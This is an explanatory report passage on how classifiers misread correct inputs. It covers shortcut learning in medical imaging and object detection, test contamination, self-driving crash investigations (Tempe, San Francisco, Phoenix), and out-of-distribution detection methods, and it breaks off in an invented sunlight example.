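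Waterbirds, a standard test for shortcuts, is a collection of pictures in which birds usually appear against the background that matches their kind. Kumar (2026) reports in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* that ordinary training gave 57.3 percent accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model did worst. Kumar found that a trained model classifies the typical pictures by a shared rule but fits the exceptions one by one, so a small fixed disturbance to the image changes its answer far more often for the exceptions. Using this difference to identify the exceptions, then giving them more weight in training, raised worst-group accuracy to 80.8 percent. With labels for each picture's group, it reached 85.8 percent.

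### Pneumonia at three hospitals

The best-known medical example is Zech, Badgeley and colleagues' *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Using a neural network design standard at the time, they trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They used the Indiana images only for testing, and no patient's images appeared in both the training and test data.

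They measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | Test at NIH | Test at Mount Sinai | Test at NIH and Mount Sinai together | Test in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
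| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did significantly worse on the other's patients than on their own. The model trained on both achieved an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test, but only 0.815 in Indiana. It also did much worse on either hospital's patients alone than on the two together. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 percent of the NIH images, so recognizing which hospital an image came from could help the model on the combined test but not within a single hospital.

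If a test combines Mount Sinai and NIH patients and pairs each patient who has pneumonia with each who doesn't, roughly 73 percent of the pairs have a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A model that can identify the hospital can rank these pairs correctly by scoring Mount Sinai patients higher. Zech and colleagues showed that a model that ignored the X-ray and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate achieved an AUC of 0.861.

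A network trained to identify the hospital from an image was right for 99.95 percent of NIH images and 99.98 percent of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital. Even within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished ward patients from emergency patients without a mistake. The researchers later discovered that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

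Ben-David and colleagues' bound would not have helped here. If a classifier can separate two hospitals this well, ½d is about 0.999, so the bound allows almost any error rate. The actual losses were far smaller than the bound allows.

To test whether the pneumonia models were actually recognising the hospital, Zech and colleagues built five artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5 percent of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on test patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When 9.9 percent of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1 percent of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 on test patients from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence for a shortcut, since the training sets had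 the same size and overall rate of disease.

The study's comparison between real hospitals is harder to interpret because NIH and Mount Sinai differed in all three kinds of shift. The patients' average ages differed by 16 years, the disease rates differed greatly, and the program that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia more liberally, including cases that a radiologist had only mentioned as possible. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are uncertain. The models trained on one hospital did not do significantly worse at Indiana, and the jointly trained model still had the highest score of the three there.

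A network that reports pneumonia because of a metal token is an example of fault-free misclassification. The token is real and the software computes its score as it was trained to, but the label is false, and the training data left out hospitals where the token means something else.

Some shortcuts also work at other hospitals, so testing a network there does not reveal them. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung, and then miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

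### Evidence that robustness has improved

Zech and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and trained them further on at most about 110,000 X-rays. Many current classifiers start from a *foundation model*, a large network that developers train on broader data and then adapt to particular tasks. Broader data should include more conditions and more combinations of them.

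There is good evidence that this helps. Researchers often train a classifier on ImageNet photographs and then test it on variants of that collection. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes several, including newly collected photographs, sketches and other artistic renditions. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the image model it introduced, also called DINOv3, improved on its predecessor by 10 percent on renditions, 6 percent on sketches and 13 percent on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult examples. The researchers used ImageNet's labels to train only a simple final layer, so the gains come mainly from the foundation model, which had learned partly from ImageNet photographs without their labels.

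Results in medical imaging are similar. *nnFoundation: 3D Foundation Models for Radiology* (2026) reports that broadly pretrained models for three-dimensional scans clearly outperformed the same networks trained from scratch under realistic clinical shifts, though accuracy still fell when the data changed. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve foundation models for microscope images of tissue with older networks and found that the foundation models were consistently more robust across eleven kinds of disturbance that occur in clinics.

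Yet Yajnik and colleagues also found diminishing returns from increasing model size, as medium-sized models withstood the disturbances as well as larger ones or better. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) likewise found that larger versions of DINOv3 did not consistently do better on medical images. In Yajnik and colleagues' tests, accuracy also dropped and varied more when they made the test images less similar to the training images.

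Classifiers built on newer models can still rely on signs of which hospital an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), by Edwin de Jong and colleagues, examined ten models that represent each tissue image as a list of numbers. These lists tended to be more alike for images from the same medical centre than for images of the same kind of tissue or cancer. When a classifier built on these numbers named the wrong cancer, it was typically because the image resembled images of other cancers from the same centre.

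*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises this study and a later one by Kömen and colleagues, who scored 20 such models on how far biology outweighs the medical centre. Scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Correcting both the image colours and the models' internal representations did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres.

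### Objects in unusual company

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, tested combinations directly. They took COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled categories of object, and measured how often two categories a and b appear together:

NPMI = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] / (−log P(a, b))

The score is positive if two objects appear together more often than chance would predict, as a toaster and a microwave do, and negative if they appear together less often, as a toaster and a car do. For each object, the researchers compared test photographs containing the objects most typically found with it to photographs containing the least typical ones.

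| Model | Measure | Typical company | Unusual company | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, no training on COCO | AP | 57.7 | 51.4 | 6.3 |
| Co-DINO, small version trained on COCO | AP | 53.2 | 44.0 | 9.2 |
| DINOv3, only the final layer trained on COCO | F1 | 71.8 | 63.2 | 8.6 |
| DINOv3, whole network trained on COCO | F1 | 79.8 | 74.3 | 5.5 |

(AP and F1 both combine how many objects a model finds with how many of its reports are right. They are not comparable with each other.)

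Across the publicly released models that Gairola and colleagues surveyed, the gap ranged from 5.4 to 11.0 points. More training data did not close it. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, had a gap of 9.5 points, while OpenCLIP, a similar model trained on about 2 billion, had a gap of 11.0. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't show that extra data widens the gap. Larger networks had smaller gaps. Co-DINO's fell from 9.5 points to 5.4 with a bigger network.

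Photographs of unusual combinations may be harder for other reasons, such as clutter or small objects. To control for this, the researchers generated 5,523 realistic scenes in which they chose the objects. They tested DINOv3 with the whole network trained on COCO. It scored about 92 when the main object appeared alone. Adding four objects typically found with it lowered the score only to 88.6, but adding four unusual ones lowered it to 48.0.

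Human raters named the main object in 98.3 percent of scenes where it was alone and in 97.3 percent of scenes where none of the objects ever appear together in COCO's training photographs. The same model's accuracy fell from 98.0 to 67.0 percent. The raters saw an early version of the scenes, but their results make it unlikely that poor rendering explains the model's drop in accuracy.

Gairola and colleagues reduced the problem by pasting objects into training photographs, favouring unlikely combinations. DINOv3's average gap fell from 22.2 points to slightly below zero on the artificial scenes, but only from 5.5 to 3.9 on real photographs. The result on real photographs is a safer guide, because the training data also included different scenes from the generator that made the artificial test scenes. An existing method that pasted objects without favouring unlikely combinations had already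 reduced the gap on real photographs to 4.1.

### Multimodal models

Multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words, rely on shortcuts too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes training two of them, from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, on examples where a familiar clue was misleading. When the training data included more kinds of misleading clue, both models did better on kinds that were not in that data. But they did worse on ordinary images, where the clues are usually right. Giving up a shortcut can therefore reduce accuracy when conditions stay the same.

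Protection against one kind of disturbance may not carry over to another. Jia and MaungMaung (2026) found in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* that versions of CLIP hardened against deliberate attacks could be more vulnerable to naturally difficult images.

Some apparent failures come from the test rather than the classifier. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 31,250 ImageNet photographs. About 38 percent contained objects from more than one category, although the original test accepts only one answer per photograph. With the new labels, the accuracy of GPT-4o, a multimodal model released in 2024, rose from 76.4 to 82.4 percent. EVA-02, a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet, stayed at about 90 percent, so the gap between them shrank from nearly 14 points to under 8.

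The image classifier EVA-02 seems to have learned how ImageNet was labelled as well as how to recognise its objects. On single-object photographs whose original label was wrong, it was right only 27 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for GPT-4o. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy on new data may therefore be a change in labelling, which is concept shift.

### When the test is already in the training data

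Developers collect training data for foundation models from the web, where the test images are often available too. A high score may therefore mean that the model was trained on the test images. In *Clean Evaluations on Contaminated Visual Language Models* (2024), researchers deliberately trained the model InternVL on test material, and its score for matching reference text rose from 0.105 to 0.150.

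Removing copies of the test images from the training data can still leave many images of the same kind. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) distinguish *sample contamination*, where the training data contain the test images or near-copies, from *domain contamination*, where they contain different images of the same kind. CLIP had seemed remarkably good at recognising objects in drawings and paintings, a task on which older models trained on ImageNet photographs did poorly. But they estimate that such images made up about 14 percent of a typical web collection for training CLIP, compared with about 1 percent of ImageNet. The share was still about 12 percent after an earlier study had removed images similar to the test sets.

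Mayilvahanan and colleagues selected 57 million natural photographs from the web collection and trained CLIP on those alone. The resulting model did noticeably worse on renditions. They concluded that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" that a model can handle unfamiliar kinds of image.

A classifier that recognises sketches because it trained on them is more useful to users, and widening the training data is a legitimate way to prevent errors. But its score on sketches is not evidence that it will cope with a condition missing from its training data. The same doubt applies to the gains reported for DINOv3 and similar models unless someone checks what their training data contained.

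Leaked test images can also distort the evidence that performance gaps persist. If a model was trained on the ordinary test images but not the altered ones, its ordinary score is too high and the drop looks larger than it should. If it was trained on both, the drop may look too small. The COCO comparison is less prone to the first problem because both groups of photographs come from the same collection, but the second could still affect it.

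Outsiders often cannot check for leaks because many developers keep their training data private. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, deliberately contaminated open models and found that existing detection methods either failed or gave inconsistent results. Their own method changes the meaning of a test image in a controlled way, on the principle that a model that has memorised the original will fail on the altered version. Kisel and colleagues took the simpler precaution of running their tests before releasing their new labels, so no model could have trained on them.

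## How do self-driving cars misread what their sensors detect?

A self-driving car's sensors measure its surroundings, and its software then labels each object, predicts where it will go and chooses a response. The software can get any of these steps wrong even when the sensors are working perfectly. It also acts on its own labels, often within a second or two, whereas a doctor decides how to act on an X-ray classifier's labels.

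### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance, and the driving system had reported no failure during the trip.

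The car had a laser scanner (*lidar*), eight radars and eleven cameras. A radar detected Herzberg early, 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. The table summarises the NTSB's published record.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stays still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | None |
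| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds back braking for one second |
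| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The software predicted an object's path from its *tracking history*, the record of its earlier positions, and from a goal it assigned according to the object's label. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. The one position left gave no speed or direction, so the software usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the new label lasted a little longer, the software had a short history again, but it also assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was travelling along that lane. Neither prediction allowed for Herzberg walking across the lanes. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

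When Uber's software changed its label for the woman pushing a bicycle, it discarded her earlier positions, which probably did more harm than the wrong label. "Bicycle" was a fair description, and her successive positions showed that she was crossing the road whatever her label, so a wrong label need not have been fatal. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

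In Tempe, the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her not being at a crosswalk and to a design that "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. It could still predict from their speed that they would cross, but only while it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians.

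In ISO's terms, this was an insufficiency of specification, and the triggering condition was fairly ordinary. The nearest crosswalk was about 115 metres away, and a brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath. Herzberg broke Arizona law by crossing there, but a designer can foresee that people will do so. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash.

### Why the car did not brake

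The car had enough time to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and its increase to 5 metres per second squared each second. By a rough calculation, the car could have stopped from 44.6 mph in about 42 metres within those limits. It was 42 metres from the point of impact a little over two seconds before it hit Herzberg. The software therefore had more than three seconds after the first detection to make a correct prediction that could have prevented the crash.

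The software first recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when only harder braking would have worked. Uber had programmed the car to hold back for one second in such emergencies while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. No sound warned the operator when that second began.

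When the delay ended, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent a collision, not if it would merely make one less severe. It therefore planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. This design reduced false alarms but worsened the response to real danger. Uber later changed the software so that the car also brakes hard to reduce the severity of a collision.

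The operator and the Volvo's own automatic braking could also have helped. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. The Volvo's braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

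Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have prevented the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was evaluating its own system, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

Uber told investigators that its repaired software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). That would have been early enough, but engineers can fix a case they already know about more easily than they can handle one they haven't anticipated.

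### San Francisco, 2023: a frontal collision labelled as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi dragged a woman about six metres along a street in San Francisco after a human-driven car hit her and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) released an analysis of the crash that it had commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

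This evidence is less independent than the federal investigation in Tempe. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and Cruise blacked out large parts of Exponent's analysis as confidential. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise in the best possible light. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote it without outside funding, but he worked from the same two reports.

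The woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had passed through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. By then, the taxi's software had correctly tracked her as a pedestrian for more than half a minute. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But it only checked whether either path would conflict with the taxi's own, so it did not treat a likely collision in the next lane as a danger.

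After the Nissan hit her, the software labelled and tracked her only intermittently. It last labelled her a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the taxi hit her. The taxi began to brake at almost the same moment, because the software had detected something in the space ahead. The taxi was still travelling at 18.6 mph when it hit her.

### Could the taxi have stopped in time?

In an analysis for Cruise, Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided hitting the woman if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before contact, so a taxi that waited for her to land would have had no time to process the danger before it had to request braking.

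The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. By Exponent's own figure, the taxi would have had about two seconds to spare if it had responded to that first collision. Exponent writes that the taxi might still have hit her, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. It also thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, since people typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

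Koopman is more critical, arguing that the pedestrian stranded in traffic and the collision a few feet away should both have been warnings. While she was crossing the taxi's lane, the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take any other action needed for safety. Koopman says the taxi may have broken this rule, though that is his reading of the law rather than a court's finding.

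His general point is convincing even if the taxi broke no law. Someone who is correctly predicted to leave the lane may still come back, and accelerating towards her leaves less time to respond if she does.

### How the wrong label set the car moving again

The taxi's sensors registered the impact, and its software used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to estimate which side of the car the woman had hit. Just before the impact, most of her body was out of view of the lidars that supplied these positions, partly because the car itself blocked them. Only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was still in view. The software placed her beside the car and labelled the frontal collision a side impact.

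The taxi's response depended on this label. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but after a side impact it was supposed to move to the outermost lane and stop there, away from traffic. The taxi was already in that lane, but its digital map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the position as a suitable place to stop. After standing still for less than a tenth of a second, the taxi drove forward at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

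According to Exponent, the software's earlier failure to keep classifying her as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage. After a collision, the software treated anything that was not a motor vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable person. The taxi was therefore programmed to assume that it might have hit someone, but it got that person's location wrong. Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

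A camera on the left side of the taxi showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but neither labelled nor tracked them. Her body resisted the taxi's movement and made one wheel turn differently from the others. The monitoring software mistook this for a malfunction of the car, which led the taxi to stop 8.8 seconds after the first contact. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued dragging her for up to 100 feet (about 30 metres).

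The side-impact label is a good example of misclassification without a fault, since the signals were real and Exponent found no departure from the software's design. The case is complicated by the map, which mislabelled a lane edge, an ordinary error in the product's data. With a correct map, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was despite the wrong collision label.

Cruise filed a recall on 7 November 2023. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the company acknowledged that its cars could try to pull over after a collision when they should stay still, for example if a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of them. NHTSA was also examining how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians more generally, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks, but those reports did not establish a second defect.

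### Tesla and the problem of glare

The sensors in Tempe detected the person in plenty of time, but an inquiry into Tesla concerns crashes in which the sensors may not have supplied a usable image. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. The regulator had received reports of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while the software was in use, including one that killed a pedestrian.

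Tesla's software relies mainly on cameras. Low sun can wash out the part of an image that contains a person, even when the camera is working properly. The regulator set out to examine whether the software could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. A car that cannot see the road can still slow down or hand control to the driver, but only if it detects the problem early enough.

According to the four reports, the crashes happened in poor visibility, but when this inquiry opened, investigators had not yet established whether the software was defective. The cameras might have missed something, the software might have misinterpreted it, or the driver might have failed to step in. A human driver might also have crashed in the same glare.

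### One towed pickup, two cars

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a backwards-facing pickup, angled across a traffic lane and the centre turn lane. A driverless Waymo car hit the pickup, and a second one hit it soon afterwards. Waymo (2024) says the tow truck was towing the pickup improperly. KERO's *Waymo issues recall after two self driving cars hit the same truck* quotes the company's explanation that a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks made its software mispredict the pickup's movement.

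A vehicle normally goes in the direction it points, but a towed vehicle may not. Suppose a tow truck pulls a pickup down a lane at 5 metres a second, with the pickup's body at 15 degrees to the lane. If the software predicts the pickup's path from the angle of its body, it will place the pickup 2.6 metres to the side after two seconds, most of the way out of the lane, when the pickup will still be in the lane behind the truck. These figures are invented, and Waymo's software presumably considers more than the angle of the body. But the example shows how the software could measure the pickup's position correctly, label it a vehicle and still plan to drive through the space it was about to occupy.

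Waymo attributes the error to prediction. That explanation fits the circumstances well, but it is the company's own account, and there is no published timeline like the one from Tempe.

When one human driver misjudges an odd-looking load, the next may not, because drivers differ in habits and experience. In the second collision, Waymo's car encountered the same pickup at the same odd angle, presumably with the same software, so it was likely to repeat the first car's error. The NTSB notes that all of Uber's 2017 Volvo XC90 test cars likewise ran the same system as the car that killed Herzberg in Tempe.

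A fleet also meets rare conditions much more often than any one driver. Suppose an average driver would encounter a condition once in 100 years. If 950 cars, the number in Cruise's recall, each drive as much as that driver, one of them will encounter it about every 38 days. Taxis usually drive much more than private cars, so a taxi fleet of that size would usually encounter it even more often. Koopman reports that Cruise's chief executive justified keeping the fleet on the road by calling the San Francisco crash an "extremely rare event", but an event that is extremely rare for one car can still be likely to happen to the fleet again.

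The same error won't necessarily recur, because a small difference in speed, distance or viewing angle can change how a car labels what it detects. If the woman in San Francisco had fallen with her leg in another position, the taxi might have correctly registered a frontal collision. But all of the company's cars with that software had the same weakness, even if only some falls would expose it.

### One repair for the whole fleet

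Shared software also makes an error much easier to correct. Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December 2023, nine days after the collisions in Phoenix. Silicon UK's *Waymo Recalls Hundreds Of Vehicles Over Software Error* quotes the company as saying that the entire fleet had it by 12 January and that the taxi service continued without interruption. The later recall covered up to 444 vehicles, but owners did not have to bring cars to a garage, and the recall served as public notice of a change Waymo had already begun to make.

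Cruise also reports that it updated its software to address the problems behind the San Francisco crash. Human drivers have no comparable method. A driver who hits an oddly towed pickup may be more careful next time, but other drivers will not learn from the mistake unless they hear about it.

A quick repair works only if engineers have found the right cause. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. The school district in Austin, Texas, said that some of these incidents happened after the company had updated the software, and that the update had not fixed the problem.

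A car might pass a stopped school bus because it fails to detect the flashing lights. Or it might detect them and stop, then wrongly predict that it is safe to continue. Better recognition of flashing lights would fix only the first error. An update can also introduce a new error in every car that installs it.

### Why incidents are not rates

These cases show how driving software can fail, but not how often. Investigators and journalists choose crashes that are serious or strange, and they rarely report how many miles the fleet drove without a crash.

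Cruise described the 2023 crash as the first in which one of its cars had injured a pedestrian, in more than five million miles of driving. A single event gives a very imprecise estimate of the rate. If such injuries occur at random, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from one in 0.9 million miles to one in about 200 million. Cruise also published the figure because of the crash, and ending a count with an accident tends to overstate the rate.

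Which events are counted matters just as much. NTSB lists 37 crashes and other incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not including Herzberg's death. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, 25 times from behind. The Uber car hit something in only two, and in one of those the operator had taken over and steered into a parked car. The total of 37 is therefore a poor measure of how often Uber's software misread the road.

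A fair comparison with human drivers uses crashes per mile, for the same kinds of crash on similar roads. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars over 56.7 million miles without a human behind the wheel, up to January 2025, with human crash rates in the same areas.

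| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with the human rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions between vehicles at intersections, with any reported injury | 96 percent lower | 87 to 99 percent lower |
| All crashes with a suspected serious injury or death | 85 percent lower | 39 to 99 percent lower |

The interval for serious injuries is wide because even 56.7 million miles contain few such crashes, but every value in it means fewer crashes. The researchers worked for Waymo, which had an interest in the result and supplied the mileage. Outsiders can check part of the work because companies must report crashes of driverless cars to the regulator. The human rate is also uncertain because people do not report every crash to the police, so the researchers had to estimate how many injuries went unreported.

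The comparison counts crashes from all causes, so it does not measure how often the cars misclassify what they detect. Waymo's cars could avoid many ordinary crashes, such as those that drunk or distracted drivers cause, and still repeat an unusual error that few human drivers would make. The result also applies only to Waymo's cars on the roads where they drove, not to Tesla's software, which a human driver supervises.

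## Can a classifier recognise inputs it was not built for?

If a driverless car's software recognises that an object is unfamiliar, the car can slow down without identifying it. *Out-of-distribution detection* methods are designed to recognise inputs unlike those a classifier was built on. They work well when unfamiliar inputs look very different from familiar ones and much less well when they look similar. They can't work when both produce the same measurements.

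### Why high confidence does not mean familiarity

A neural network computes a raw score f for each of the K labels it knows. It then usually converts these scores into confidences with the *softmax* formula:

confidence in label k = e^(f_k) / [e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K)]

The confidences always add up to 100 percent, with no share for "something else". A network trained on cats and dogs therefore has to divide that 100 percent between the two even when the picture shows an airplane.

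Softmax also depends only on the differences between raw scores. Scores of 4 for cat and 1 for dog give 95 percent confidence in "cat", but so do scores of −6 and −9, even though scores that low might mean the picture resembles neither animal.

A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy. When its confidence is 90 percent, for example, it is right about 90 percent of the time. Neural networks are often overconfident even on familiar data. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by the same number before applying softmax. Dividing by 2 reduces the 95 percent above to 82 percent. But engineers choose that number using familiar examples, so the correction is not guaranteed to work on unfamiliar ones.

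### More confidence farther from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence can even rise as inputs move further from the training data. The proof covers networks built from ReLU units, a very common type, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every raw score changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line.

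When an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the scaled input eventually stays in one linear region of the network, where the raw scores change at constant rates. If these rates differ, the gap between the highest score and the rest grows without limit, and the softmax confidence approaches 100 percent. Hein and colleagues proved that for almost any x, and any ε above zero, some α gives a confidence of at least 1 − ε.

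If the two scores in that last region are 0.5α + 1 and 0.3α + 2, confidence in the first label is 73 percent at α = 10, 99.3 percent at α = 30 and over 99.9999 percent at α = 100, even though the network was trained on no examples near there. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because it divides both scores by a fixed number and the gap between them still grows without limit.

The theorem assumes that no two labels' scores change in exactly the same way within a region, which is nearly always true of a trained network. A more important limitation is that pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, so an image can be only so far from the training data. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. It shows that a classifier can be highly confident about unfamiliar inputs, but not that it will be highly confident about every unfamiliar photograph.

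Some methods reduce the problem. Hein and colleagues trained networks to assign equal confidence to every label when the input was random noise, which also lowered confidence on unrelated photographs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class that receives most of the confidence when an input is far from the training data. Neither method guarantees much about unfamiliar inputs close to familiar ones.

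### Four ways to measure strangeness

An out-of-distribution detector scores each input and flags it if the score crosses a threshold. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual scores measure something other than whether an input is unfamiliar.

The simplest method flags an input when the classifier's highest softmax confidence is too low. Some variants use the highest raw score instead, which keeps the overall level that softmax discards. These methods detect inputs that fall between known labels, but these can include familiar inputs, such as a photograph containing both a cat and a dog. Li and colleagues tested how well confidence-based scores separated ImageNet photographs with several correct labels from unfamiliar photographs, and found an AUC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

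Another method trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measures how much they disagree. Suppose one network gives 95 percent to "cat" and another gives 95 percent to "dog". Their average is 50–50, as it would be if both were undecided, but here the uncertainty comes from disagreement. The average has an uncertainty of 1 bit, while each network alone has only 0.29, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.71. The method relies on training to make the networks agree on familiar inputs while leaving them free to differ on others. With enough familiar data, however, they may also come to agree on strange inputs. Li and colleagues used a related method to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, and it became worse at detecting other inputs as they added training data.

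A *generative model* learns the distribution of familiar inputs without using labels. It estimates the likelihood p(x) of an input x, and the detector flags inputs with a low likelihood. But this likelihood alone doesn't determine whether an input is more likely to have come from somewhere else. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers assigns −2 and 2 the same low likelihood, although −2 is about 400 times more likely under the familiar curve than under the unfamiliar one. Flagging numbers with a low likelihood under this model gives a calculated AUC of 0.86, while flagging larger numbers gives 0.92. However, choosing to flag larger numbers requires some knowledge of the unfamiliar data.

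The remaining method measures distance. Just before its final scores, a network represents each input x as a list of numbers called *features*, e(x). The detector first computes the average features μ_c of the training examples with each label c, and a matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and how far they vary together. It then finds the label whose examples are closest to the new input:

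D²(x) = smallest value over all c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

This is the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures distance in units of the features' normal variation.

### A distance example with sunlight

Imagine a launch detector with just two features, a spot's brightness and how far it moves in ten seconds. In the training data, launches have an average brightness of 50 units and move 4 kilometres, while background spots average 10 units and do not move. Within each group, the standard deviations are 10 units and 1 kilometre, and the features vary independently. The formula then reduces to:

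D² = [(brightness − average) / 10]² + [(movement − average) / 1]²

If the features follow bell curves, 95 percent of launches have a D² below 5.99 when measured from the launch average, so the detector flags any spot whose D² is above 5.99 from both averages. All these figures are invented.

| Spot | Brightness | Movement (km) | D² from launches | D² from background | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
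| Missile | 45 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 32.5 | Familiar, launch |
| Dim cloud | 15 | 0.5 | 24.5 | 0.5 | Familiar, background |
| Very bright, motionless glint | 90 | 0 | 32 | 64 | Unfamiliar |
| Clouds that catch the sun one after another | 55 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 32.5 | Familiar, launch |

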